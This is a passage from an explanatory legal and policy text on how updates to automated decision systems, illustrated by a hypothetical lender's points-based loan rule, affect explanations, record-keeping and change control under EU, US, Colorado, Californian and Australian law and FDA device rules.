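Updates also cause problems for the people who work with a model. In June, a loan officer might see the lender approve an applicant with two years in the job and €8,000 in savings, then in September see it refuse another applicant with the same record. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

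The officer can work out the answer by comparing the two versions of this simple rule. The points for employment rose by 4, those for savings fell by 8, and the cut-off rose by 2, so an applicant who had exactly enough points is now 6 short. A change to a model with thousands of interacting weights can't be explained this simply. Even with the points table, the officer might not know whether the lender changed the weights because of a recession, because applicants were gaming the rule, or because it happened to retrain on a different sample.

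Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that keeping records does not necessarily solve the problem. The lender may have logged the change in a document that staff can't consult in time, or in terms they don't understand. Experienced users also learn when to trust a system. After an update, their sense of its strengths and weaknesses may be out of date without their realising it.

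The main example is a hospital system that recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After a software upgrade to the hospital's scanners, the developer retrains the model on newer cases. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. Doctors who have used the system for eight months have no time to investigate the change in an emergency.

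Announcing every update would bury important changes among trivial ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The developer first chooses a set of measurements that describe how well the system is working. Let m(t₀) be their values when the hospital began using the system, and m(tᵢ) their values after update number i. The developer discloses the update if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ measures the distance between the two sets of values and ε is the largest change that staff do not need to know about. The rule covers updates that leave the system within its required standards. If an update takes it outside them, the developer may have to withdraw the update or have the system reassessed.

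A simple choice of Δ adds up the sizes of the individual changes. Suppose the developer tracks accuracy, the false-alarm rate and the share of patients over 75 for whom the system recommends a transfer. The update changes these from 0.91, 0.12 and 0.30 to 0.92, 0.10 and 0.38. The distance is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.11. If ε is 0.10, the distance exceeds it and the developer has to tell the staff, even though the system has become more accurate. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner in the software that names the affected patients and links to a comparison.

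The rule's result depends on what the developer measures. If the developer had tracked only accuracy and false alarms, the distance would have been 0.03 and the doctors would not have been told about the update. Always comparing with the original version keeps many small updates from adding up to a large change unnoticed. But a doctor who joined after the fourth update learned how that version behaved, so the original is the wrong starting point for her. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether different forms of disclosure help people use such systems well.

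They also want users to acknowledge these notices, so that responsibility is clear if something goes wrong. Suppose the system is updated without a doctor's knowledge, and four days later it tells the doctor to wait when the patient should be transferred. The developer can show that the system met its standards, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. If the developer had decided the change was too small to disclose, then under the proposal, the developer would be accountable for that decision.

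Refused applicants need more specific information than a summary of average changes. The lender could store the advice given in each notice and, before releasing a new version of the system, test whether that advice still holds. This would have shown that two years and €8,000 were no longer enough, perhaps in time to warn the applicant.

### When equally accurate models disagree

An update can reverse a decision even if the world has not changed and the new model is no better than the old one. Suppose the lender's old and new rules would have predicted defaults equally well in June, but only one would have approved an applicant with two years in the job and €8,000 in savings. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which models with similar overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

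In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) measure this disagreement separately for each person. They collect models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's and count how many give each answer. The person's "conflict ratio" is the share of models in the minority, so it can be at most 0.5. If 30 of 100 models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, her conflict ratio is 0.3.

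They applied the method to COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending in the United States. An exhaustive search found more than two million simple decision trees that were accurate enough to count, and about 52% of people received conflicting predictions from them. A set of just 500 models, trained in more ordinary ways, gave conflicting predictions for about 48%. One model that differs from the rest is enough to count as a conflict, so these figures do not mean that the models were evenly split on half the cases. The conflict ratio is more informative because it distinguishes a single differing model from an even split.

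An organisation can underestimate the disagreement if it trains all its models on the same sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were equally likely to have either outcome. Much of the disagreement did not appear among models trained on one shared sample, while 200 models trained on random resamples of the data approximated it well. A lender could realistically do this for a simple model and check a disputed case against the results.

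It is less clear what should happen when the models disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues count strong disagreement as a reason to overturn a refusal, because the lender's own evidence doesn't favour refusing over approving. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations involve a person in such cases. But in their artificial data, toss-up cases with the same features were split evenly between the two outcomes, so a reviewer with only those features could do no better than the models. The reviewer would need new information, such as a letter from the applicant's employer.

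Reversing every refusal on which some model disagrees would also make the rule more lenient and lead to more defaults. The lender would have to decide how much disagreement is enough to reverse a refusal, and that threshold would become another criterion. The approvals are just as arbitrary, but approved applicants have no reason to complain.

### Which version should settle a dispute

If the applicant contests her June refusal, the reviewer should use the version that made the decision. Suppose again that the lender recorded two years in the job when she had worked there for three. With the correct figure, the June version gives her 30 + 30 = 60 points, so the mistake caused the refusal. The September version gives her 36 + 24 = 60, which is below its cut-off of 62. A reviewer who used that version would wrongly conclude that the mistake made no difference.

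Using the wrong version of the rule can also make a correct decision look like a mistake. An applicant with five years in her job and €1,000 in savings scored 55 in June and would score 64 in September. The lender applied its June rule properly, so she has no error to contest but good reason to reapply.

Predictive multiplicity, where many models are equally accurate, makes it more important to keep the original version. Without that version, an organisation could pick whichever model supports the decision it wants to defend. A lender cannot show that it followed its rule in June by showing that a comparable model would also have refused the applicant.

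To reproduce a decision, the lender has to keep the processing code and the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision, as well as the weights and the cut-off. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that changes to data processing or to other software can also alter a system's outputs. Suppose the June software counted only complete years in a job and the September software counts months as well. If a reviewer puts the June weights into the September software, someone who has been in her job for two and a half years gets 25 points for employment instead of 20.

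Even reproducing a decision exactly shows only that the lender followed its rule, and the rule may have been faulty. Huang and Grote allow people to use later information, such as an approved policy change, to challenge an earlier decision. If the lender drops a feature in September because it found the feature unreliable, applicants refused in June have a reason to ask for a review. The lender can then use the June version to find out which refusals depended on that feature.

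## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

An applicant who is refused a loan can check the lender's reason only if she knows which rule the lender applied, and the lender may not want to tell her. The explanation she can legally demand depends on where she lives and, in some places, on whether a person took part in the decision. The table compares five laws.

| Law | Who must explain | What they must disclose | Which rule the explanation concerns |
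|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations that make significant decisions by automated means alone, including some credit-scoring firms | The personal data used and how the procedure led to the result | The one actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisations that base significant decisions on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The one behind the decision taken |
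| Regulation B (US) | Lenders | The specific main reasons for a refusal | The one whose factors the lender actually considered |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Businesses whose software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in significant decisions | The purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person | The one that produced that person's result |
| Privacy Principles (Australia) | Government agencies and larger businesses | The kinds of data and decisions involved, in a privacy policy | None in particular |

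None of the five obliges an organisation to decide later cases in line with an explanation it has already given.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made entirely by machine that significantly affect someone. Its preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

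The EU's Court of Justice answered the question of what a decision-maker must explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal.

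An Austrian court ruled that the firm owed CK more information. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judge asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the range of data that earned each value. The expert said that, to let her check all this, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

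The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. An organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The hypothetical lender's whole formula fits in a sentence, so it would probably meet this standard by telling its applicant how many points each feature earned her and how many she needed.

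The Court also suggested that an Austrian judge could accept a counterfactual explanation. That makes it easier for firms with complicated models to comply, but the firm chooses which counterfactual to disclose, which creates the risk that Huang and Grote identified. The Court wanted to help people contest decisions, so a judge would have reason to reject a counterfactual that hides the factor most open to challenge.

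### Which version European law covers

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must describe the rule used in the original decision. If the applicant who was refused in June asks for an explanation in October, the lender can't answer with its September rule. Under that rule she would have scored 48 against a cut-off of 62, so she would be told she had been 14 points short when she had been 10 short. A lender that overwrites old versions of its rule may therefore be unable to give the required explanation, although the court didn't discuss record-keeping in its judgment.

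CK's case raised a similar problem, because the result she received differed from the one used against her. The CJEU held that if the referring court confirmed the discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the result it actually used.

The GDPR separately lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. An applicant could therefore find a mistake in her employment record even if the organisation had fully explained the rule it used to decide her case.

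It is harder for CK to check whether the lender treated other people the same way. The expert's list of scores would have helped, but it contained other people's data. The Court ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal such data must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right also may not cover decisions that people share with machines. If a loan officer seriously considers the score along with other evidence and makes up her own mind, the decision isn't fully automated. The Court has narrowed this gap for credit-scoring firms. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling on the German firm SCHUFA, the score itself counts as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring firm must then give the explanation,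 as Dun & Bradstreet had to.

According to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026), the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that the decisions lacked meaningful human involvement and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since changed its practices, but it was still fined for the earlier decisions. It has appealed.

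These rights may also change, because a separate EU proposal would alter the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions. In a May 2026 report by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026), experts objected that the proposal went beyond the technical adjustments that the EU's fast-track "omnibus" procedure is meant for.

### How a regulator would apply the judgment

The judgment leaves a lot of detail to national regulators. The Dutch authority published draft guidance on the subject in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. Such guidance can't change the GDPR, but it shows what the regulator is likely to enforce.

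The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish two kinds of explanation, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). An organisation should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data it may use and the overall weight of each factor. A person can then ask for a specific explanation of their own case, which should include their data, the weights and intermediate scores that led to the decision, and how the data relates to the outcome.

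The general explanation is the one an update can most easily make false. Our lender might publish its points table on the application form in June and change its rule in September. Someone who applies in October is entitled to a description of the rule used in October, so the lender has to revise the form too. The specific explanation of a June refusal should stay the same however often the form changes.

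Under the draft, an organisation that wants to use an opaque model must establish beforehand whether it can explain the model's decisions. The authority doubts that current techniques are good enough for the most opaque models, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Asking a language model to explain its own decision doesn't count, because the answer describes a plausible route to the result that may have nothing to do with how the model produced it. The draft also discourages vague wording, citing an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

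A specific explanation can help someone challenge a decision even when it doesn't help them reapply. A man in Finland asked why a lender had automatically refused him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could not change either fact, but both gave him grounds to allege discrimination.

As of May, the authority planned to publish final guidance later in 2026, according to its notice for *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a workshop at the CPDP privacy conference.

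### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include judging whether people are creditworthy.

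Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little for someone refused by a fully automated decision. It matters more when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer relies partly on a score, her decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but it is still based on the system's output, so her bank would have to explain how the score affected it. However, "main elements" is less exact than the GDPR standard, and no court has yet established whether it includes the weights.

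It is unclear when people can start to use this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in an Austrian ministry's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's other rules. The rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them will now apply to credit scoring and similar uses from 2 December 2027. The amendments don't mention Article 86, so its date is formally unchanged.

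Most lenders probably do not have to explain their decisions under Article 86 yet. Another amended provision exempts organisations from nearly all of the Act if their high-risk system was in service before the new date, unless its design later changes significantly. That exemption seems to include Article 86. A bank that uses a scoring system today could therefore avoid the duty in 2026, and even in 2028 if it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

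A significant redesign in 2028 would give applicants a right to an explanation, which they lacked under the old version. Lenders therefore have a reason, unrelated to accuracy or fairness to applicants, to keep an old system.

### American reasons for refusal

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, covers both human and automated decisions, so a refused borrower doesn't have to know that an algorithm was involved to seek an explanation. A lender generally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days.

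The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that refuses someone under its June rule therefore can't take the reasons from its September rule. The notice comes so soon after the application that the lender will often still be using the June rule when it writes the notice. Under the European right, the explanation can come later, after several updates to the rule, because the person has to ask for it.

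An American notice usually contains less than a European explanation. For our applicant, it could be enough for the notice to give "length of employment" as the reason, without mentioning her 50 points, the cut-off or the savings that would have got her a loan. She would have to work out for herself how much to change.

Lenders have sometimes worried that complex models make it difficult to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB took the position that a lender can't use a model that prevents it from giving such reasons. The circular interprets Regulation B and creates no duty of its own. If it were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give these reasons, but they would have more room to argue about how specific a reason from a complex model has to be.

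Regulation B is less helpful to someone who wants to reconstruct an old decision. Lenders must generally keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. But under the commentary, a lender that makes the decision mechanically may keep only the data it entered into the system. The rule does not clearly require the lender to keep the version of the model that processed the data, so an investigator could have the applicant's two years and €6,000 but be unable to recalculate her score.

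### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations cover decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care as well as credit. A business that already uses software to replace or largely replace human judgement in these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. It must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. Afterwards, a person can ask for a plain-language account of why the business used the software, how the software processed their data to produce its output, and how the business used that output to decide.

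The explanation must concern the output for that person, which suggests that it should describe the version of the system that processed her data. A general description of the latest model would not explain why an employer rejected an applicant six months earlier.

Many borrowers won't benefit from the California right, however, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which governs privacy at financial institutions. This includes much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. A job applicant rejected by an employer's screening software is more likely to be able to use the right.

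Colorado's SB 26-189 also imposes duties from 1 January 2027, including one to report updates, but a court order limits the state's enforcement. For now, someone refused a loan in Colorado can rely more safely on Regulation B, which applies nationwide.

### Australia's notice to everyone

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must tell the public about certain automated decision-making through their privacy policies. This requirement does not extend to explaining individual decisions. According to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), the Act covers Australian government agencies, most businesses with a turnover above A$3 million, and some smaller businesses, such as health services.

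The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. According to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*, the policy must list the kinds of personal information involved, the kinds of decisions the program makes alone, and the kinds it helps people make.

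The Australian requirement is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it includes software that only assists a person. Piper Alderman report that, under the Australian regulator's guidance, a business is covered even if it only permits staff to use an AI chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) lists credit scoring and lending among the other uses that may be covered.

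But a refused applicant can learn little from a privacy policy, even an accurate one. Our lender could write that it uses employment history and savings to decide on loans. That would be true in both June and September, because the lender changed the weights and the cut-off without adding any new kind of data. The applicant could find out that software was involved, which might prompt her to ask further questions, but she would not learn why the lender refused her or that the rule had changed.

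### What organisations may keep secret

Most of these laws let an organisation withhold something to protect trade secrets or prevent cheating, but they differ in who decides how much.

Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority or court has the final say on whether an organisation can withhold information as a business secret. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information where disclosure would endanger such a secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance this way. The firm has to submit the allegedly secret information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's in each case. Dun & Bradstreet might therefore be able to withhold its exact formula from CK, but it would still have to show the formula to the judge.

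The Dutch draft takes a similar approach to gaming. According to PPC Land, an organisation may limit an explanation if it faces a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation. It must still explain as much as it can, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain. A general worry about economic interests isn't enough. Colombia's planning department would have struggled to pass this test by appealing to the country's financial stability.

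For our lender, the result of the test would depend on the feature. The lender could show that applicants borrow money for a week to inflate their savings, and it might then be able to withhold the exact number of points for savings. It would have a much weaker case for withholding the points for years of employment, because an employer can confirm them. If it required a year of bank statements, it might lose its reason to withhold the savings points too.

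California lets businesses leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken their ability to resist fraud or detect security incidents. The business initially decides what falls into these categories. In Australia, organisations need not disclose commercially confidential information about their systems, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026), though a privacy policy would rarely contain enough detail to reveal any. Such an exception is less necessary under Regulation B, because a lender can state its main reasons without disclosing its formula.

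The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. So if a bank's fraud detector blocks an application before anyone scores it, the applicant can't use Article 86 to find out why. She may still have rights under the GDPR if no person took part in the decision.

The broadest exception is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts someone's content to send a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. No statement is required for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which the preamble describes as material spread by deliberately manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Platforms handle so much spam that explaining each decision would be expensive, and each explanation could help spammers adjust their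 next attempt.

A platform has to decide that something is spam before it can rely on the exception. If its filter wrongly flags an honest shopkeeper's advertisements as spam, the shopkeeper is still legally entitled to a statement of reasons, because the advertisements were not deceptive. But the platform believes it owes none, so the shopkeeper may receive nothing and not know what to challenge.

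### When the advice expires

Our applicant saved another €2,000 to reach the €8,000 mentioned in her June notice, and the lender refused her again under its September rule.

In the EU, she is entitled to a second explanation if the second refusal was fully automated. The lender must describe the September rule, so she can compare the two explanations and see that her savings now count for less. American law also entitles her to new reasons, but she would learn much less about what had changed from a reason such as "insufficient savings". Neither law lets her insist on the June rule, because each governs how the lender explains its decision, and the lender explained both decisions properly.

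Her position would be much stronger if the June advice had been false when the lender gave it. Suppose the cut-off in June was already 65. With two years in the job she would have needed €9,000, so €8,000 would have failed even without an update. The lender would then have misdescribed the procedure it applied, which breaches the GDPR. She could complain to the regulator and seek compensation, but she would have to prove harm. The extra €2,000 is not a loss, because she still has it, but she might point to the cost of a more expensive loan she took elsewhere while she waited.

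She followed the advice and the lender refused her. Without the June version, which the lender holds, she can't tell whether the advice was wrong from the start or became wrong later. If she asks for an explanation of the June decision and the lender can't reproduce it, a regulator may be more willing to investigate.

Other areas of law might help her where the explanation rules don't. If the notice had promised a loan to anyone who reached €8,000 by 31 December, she could argue that the lender had made a binding offer, or at least that she had reasonably relied on its promise. Whether she succeeded would depend on national contract law and the notice's exact wording. Consumer-protection law might also treat the notice as misleading if the lender had already scheduled the September change when it sent the notice but didn't mention it. Public bodies may have further duties under administrative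 law.

The statement "€8,000 would have been enough" is a weak basis for either claim because it describes a past decision. It is also close to the form of explanation that the CJEU was willing to accept. A lender can meet its duty to explain with a sentence that many applicants will take as advice, without adding that the rule may change before they apply again.

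## What the law requires before a deployed system is changed

The laws on explanations apply once a lender has refused someone. Other rules apply earlier, when the lender changes its decision system. The hypothetical lender retrains its model every quarter. Its September update raised the points for each year in the job from 10 to 12, lowered the points for each €1,000 of savings from 5 to 4, and raised the cut-off from 60 to 62.

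Change control is an organisation's procedure for proposing, testing, approving, recording and announcing changes to a deployed system. The table shows how much of this procedure four regimes require for a quarterly retraining. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, so its rules would apply to a hospital's diagnostic software but not to a lender.

| Regime | Plan in advance | Test | Outside approval | Record | Announce to |
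|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Optional, but can avoid a new assessment | Yes | None for credit scoring | Yes | Organisations that use the system |
| FDA change plans | Yes | Yes, against limits set in advance | Once, for the plan | Yes | The device's users |
| US bank guidance | Monitoring plan recommended | Recommended | None | Recommended | Nobody outside the bank |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | No | None | Yes, for three years | Businesses that use the software |

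None of the four obliges an organisation to tell past applicants or patients that the rule has changed.

### When an update counts as a new system in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, the company responsible for developing a high-risk system, called the provider, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. A substantially modified system legally counts as new and needs another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

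A lender that builds its own scoring system is the provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, whether the September update counts as a substantial modification will depend mostly on what the lender wrote in its first assessment. If the lender described the quarterly retraining and set limits for the weights and the cut-off, an update within those limits is not a substantial modification. If it never mentioned retraining, it has to work out whether the update affects compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a lender whose new model is slightly less accurate for young applicants could argue that the update affects compliance or that it does not.

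Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that such systems adapt automatically, unlike a lender's model that staff retrain and decide whether to release. But the lender probably doesn't need this exemption, because the definition in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes. CERRE takes a similar view of a hospital system that its developer recalibrates under a plan declared in advance.

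Even when the lender needs a new assessment, it doesn't have to wait for permission. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, which does not yet include the 2026 amendments, providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems carry out the assessment themselves. CERRE notes that general EU product guidance doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

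Customers can also change a system. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants, then uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people may now get interviews. If the vendor did not foresee the adjustment in its assessment and the adjustment affects compliance, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it. The case would be clearer if the retailer started using the system to choose existing staff for promotion, because that would change the system's purpose.

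The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It is hard to judge whether a modification is substantial by its technical size. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, discuss the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, which is one third of the computing used in training. They cite the objection that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour with hardly any computing. Our lender can raise its cut-off from 60 to 62 by editing one number, and everyone who scores 60 will lose approval.

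The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must keep the technical documentation, which describes changes to the system, available to the authorities for ten years. After release, they must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. An organisation that buys the system gets instructions listing any changes the provider planned in advance, but people judged using the system have no right to them.

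These duties are hardest to meet for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and may adapt as they work. An agent's behaviour can change without anyone releasing a new version. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

### How a lawful update can reverse decisions

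Suppose 600 of next quarter's applicants have two years in their job and €8,000 in savings, and another 600 have five years and €1,000. Under the June rule, the savers score 60 and get loans, while the long-serving applicants score 55 and don't. Under the September rule, which has a cut-off of 62, the long-serving applicants score 64 and get loans, while the savers score 56 and don't.

If 5% of each group would default, the lender approves as many people as before, has as many defaults and is equally accurate, but 1,200 people get a different decision. A test that compares only totals would show no difference between the two versions, and an update within the lender's planned limits would not need a new assessment.

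Retraining can have this effect even if nobody intends to change the criteria, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) cites work showing that an updated model can make mistakes on cases its predecessor handled correctly.

An update can also affect another system's decisions. CERRE describes a hospital where one system predicts surgical risk, and another uses that prediction to decide how readily to raise an alarm about patients recovering on the ward. The developer recalibrates the risk system on newer patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. If some patients now fall into a lower risk class, the ward system will wait longer before raising an alarm for them. The update may comply fully with the risk system's plan even though nobody has tested the ward system with the new scores.

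### Change plans for medical devices

American law covers planned updates in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the current version dates from August 2025.

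Suppose a manufacturer sells software that recommends whether to transfer stroke patients to another hospital, and wants to retrain it every quarter. Its plan must first describe the modifications, which in this case are retraining on recent cases and moving the threshold for a transfer within a stated range. It must then include a protocol for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each version, with acceptance criteria that the version has to meet. The software might have to catch at least 90% of the patients who need a transfer, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 12%. Finally, the plan must include an impact assessment that compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

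A version that catches 92% of these patients with a 10% false-alarm rate can go into use without another submission to the FDA. The manufacturer documents the change and updates the labelling as the plan specifies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that an approved device must also remain safe and effective for the exemption to apply.

A version that catches only 88% fails. The manufacturer can keep the old version in use, since the FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a breach of the plan. The manufacturer can also apply for authorisation of the modified device or of a revised plan. If it releases the failed version anyway, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

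The manufacturer has to test every new version, because past success is weak evidence that the next retraining will work. Choi and colleagues trained language models to detect false answers, repeating each of 36 set-ups 59 times. With one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required standard and several did little better than chance.

If each retraining fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is

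(1 − p)ⁿ.

After four successful quarterly updates, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of four successes in a row. The manufacturer would need 59 successes in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%, which would take almost 15 years. It could learn the failure rate sooner by repeating the training many times on the same data, although new data might change the rate. Medical models may also fail less often than the language models in this experiment.

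So far, few manufacturers have obtained change plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. A list of modifications was reported for 90% of these plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence with users.

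New quality-system rules for device manufacturers, based on an international standard, took effect in February 2026. Manufacturers must follow them when they make planned changes. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime was still a non-binding draft.

### Guidance for American banks

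On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on models, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank replaced its scoring model with a large language model, the guidance wouldn't cover the new model, but the regulators would still expect the bank to choose suitable controls.

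The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Our lender's rule might count as a model if analysts had estimated its weights from repayment records, but probably not if managers had simply chosen the same weights, even though each applicant would get the same decision either way.

A bank that followed the guidance would monitor whether its model still performed as expected when its customers or the market changed. It would compare predictions with actual repayments and consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if the gap exceeded limits the bank had set. Experts with enough independence and influence would challenge the developers' choices. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validating it if it warns the people concerned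 and adds controls, such as limits on how staff use the model. How often the bank validates the model depends partly on the frequency and scope of the changes. The bank would document all this, but it would not need a regulator's permission to release the September version.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Refusing good borrowers can cost a bank money, so the guidance gives it some reason to avoid doing so, but no reason to honour advice it gave to people it refused earlier. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

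### Colorado's duty to report updates

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require software developers to notify their business customers of any "material update" within a reasonable time. The law covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Material updates include new model parameters or default settings if the developer knows, or should know, that they are likely to materially affect the software's output or performance in its intended use. A company that sold the September scoring rule to banks would have to notify them of it, but not of a bug fix that had no material effect on the scores.

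A lender that develops a model only for its own use is not a "developer" under the law, so it doesn't have to report its updates. As a user of the software, it must still keep compliance records for three years. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must also describe the software's role and explain how the applicant can ask for more information, including the version number if there is one. An applicant who was refused twice could therefore discover that the lender had used different versions, though she might not learn how the weights had changed.

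Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that a court order bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction.

### Whether approval keeps outdated models in use

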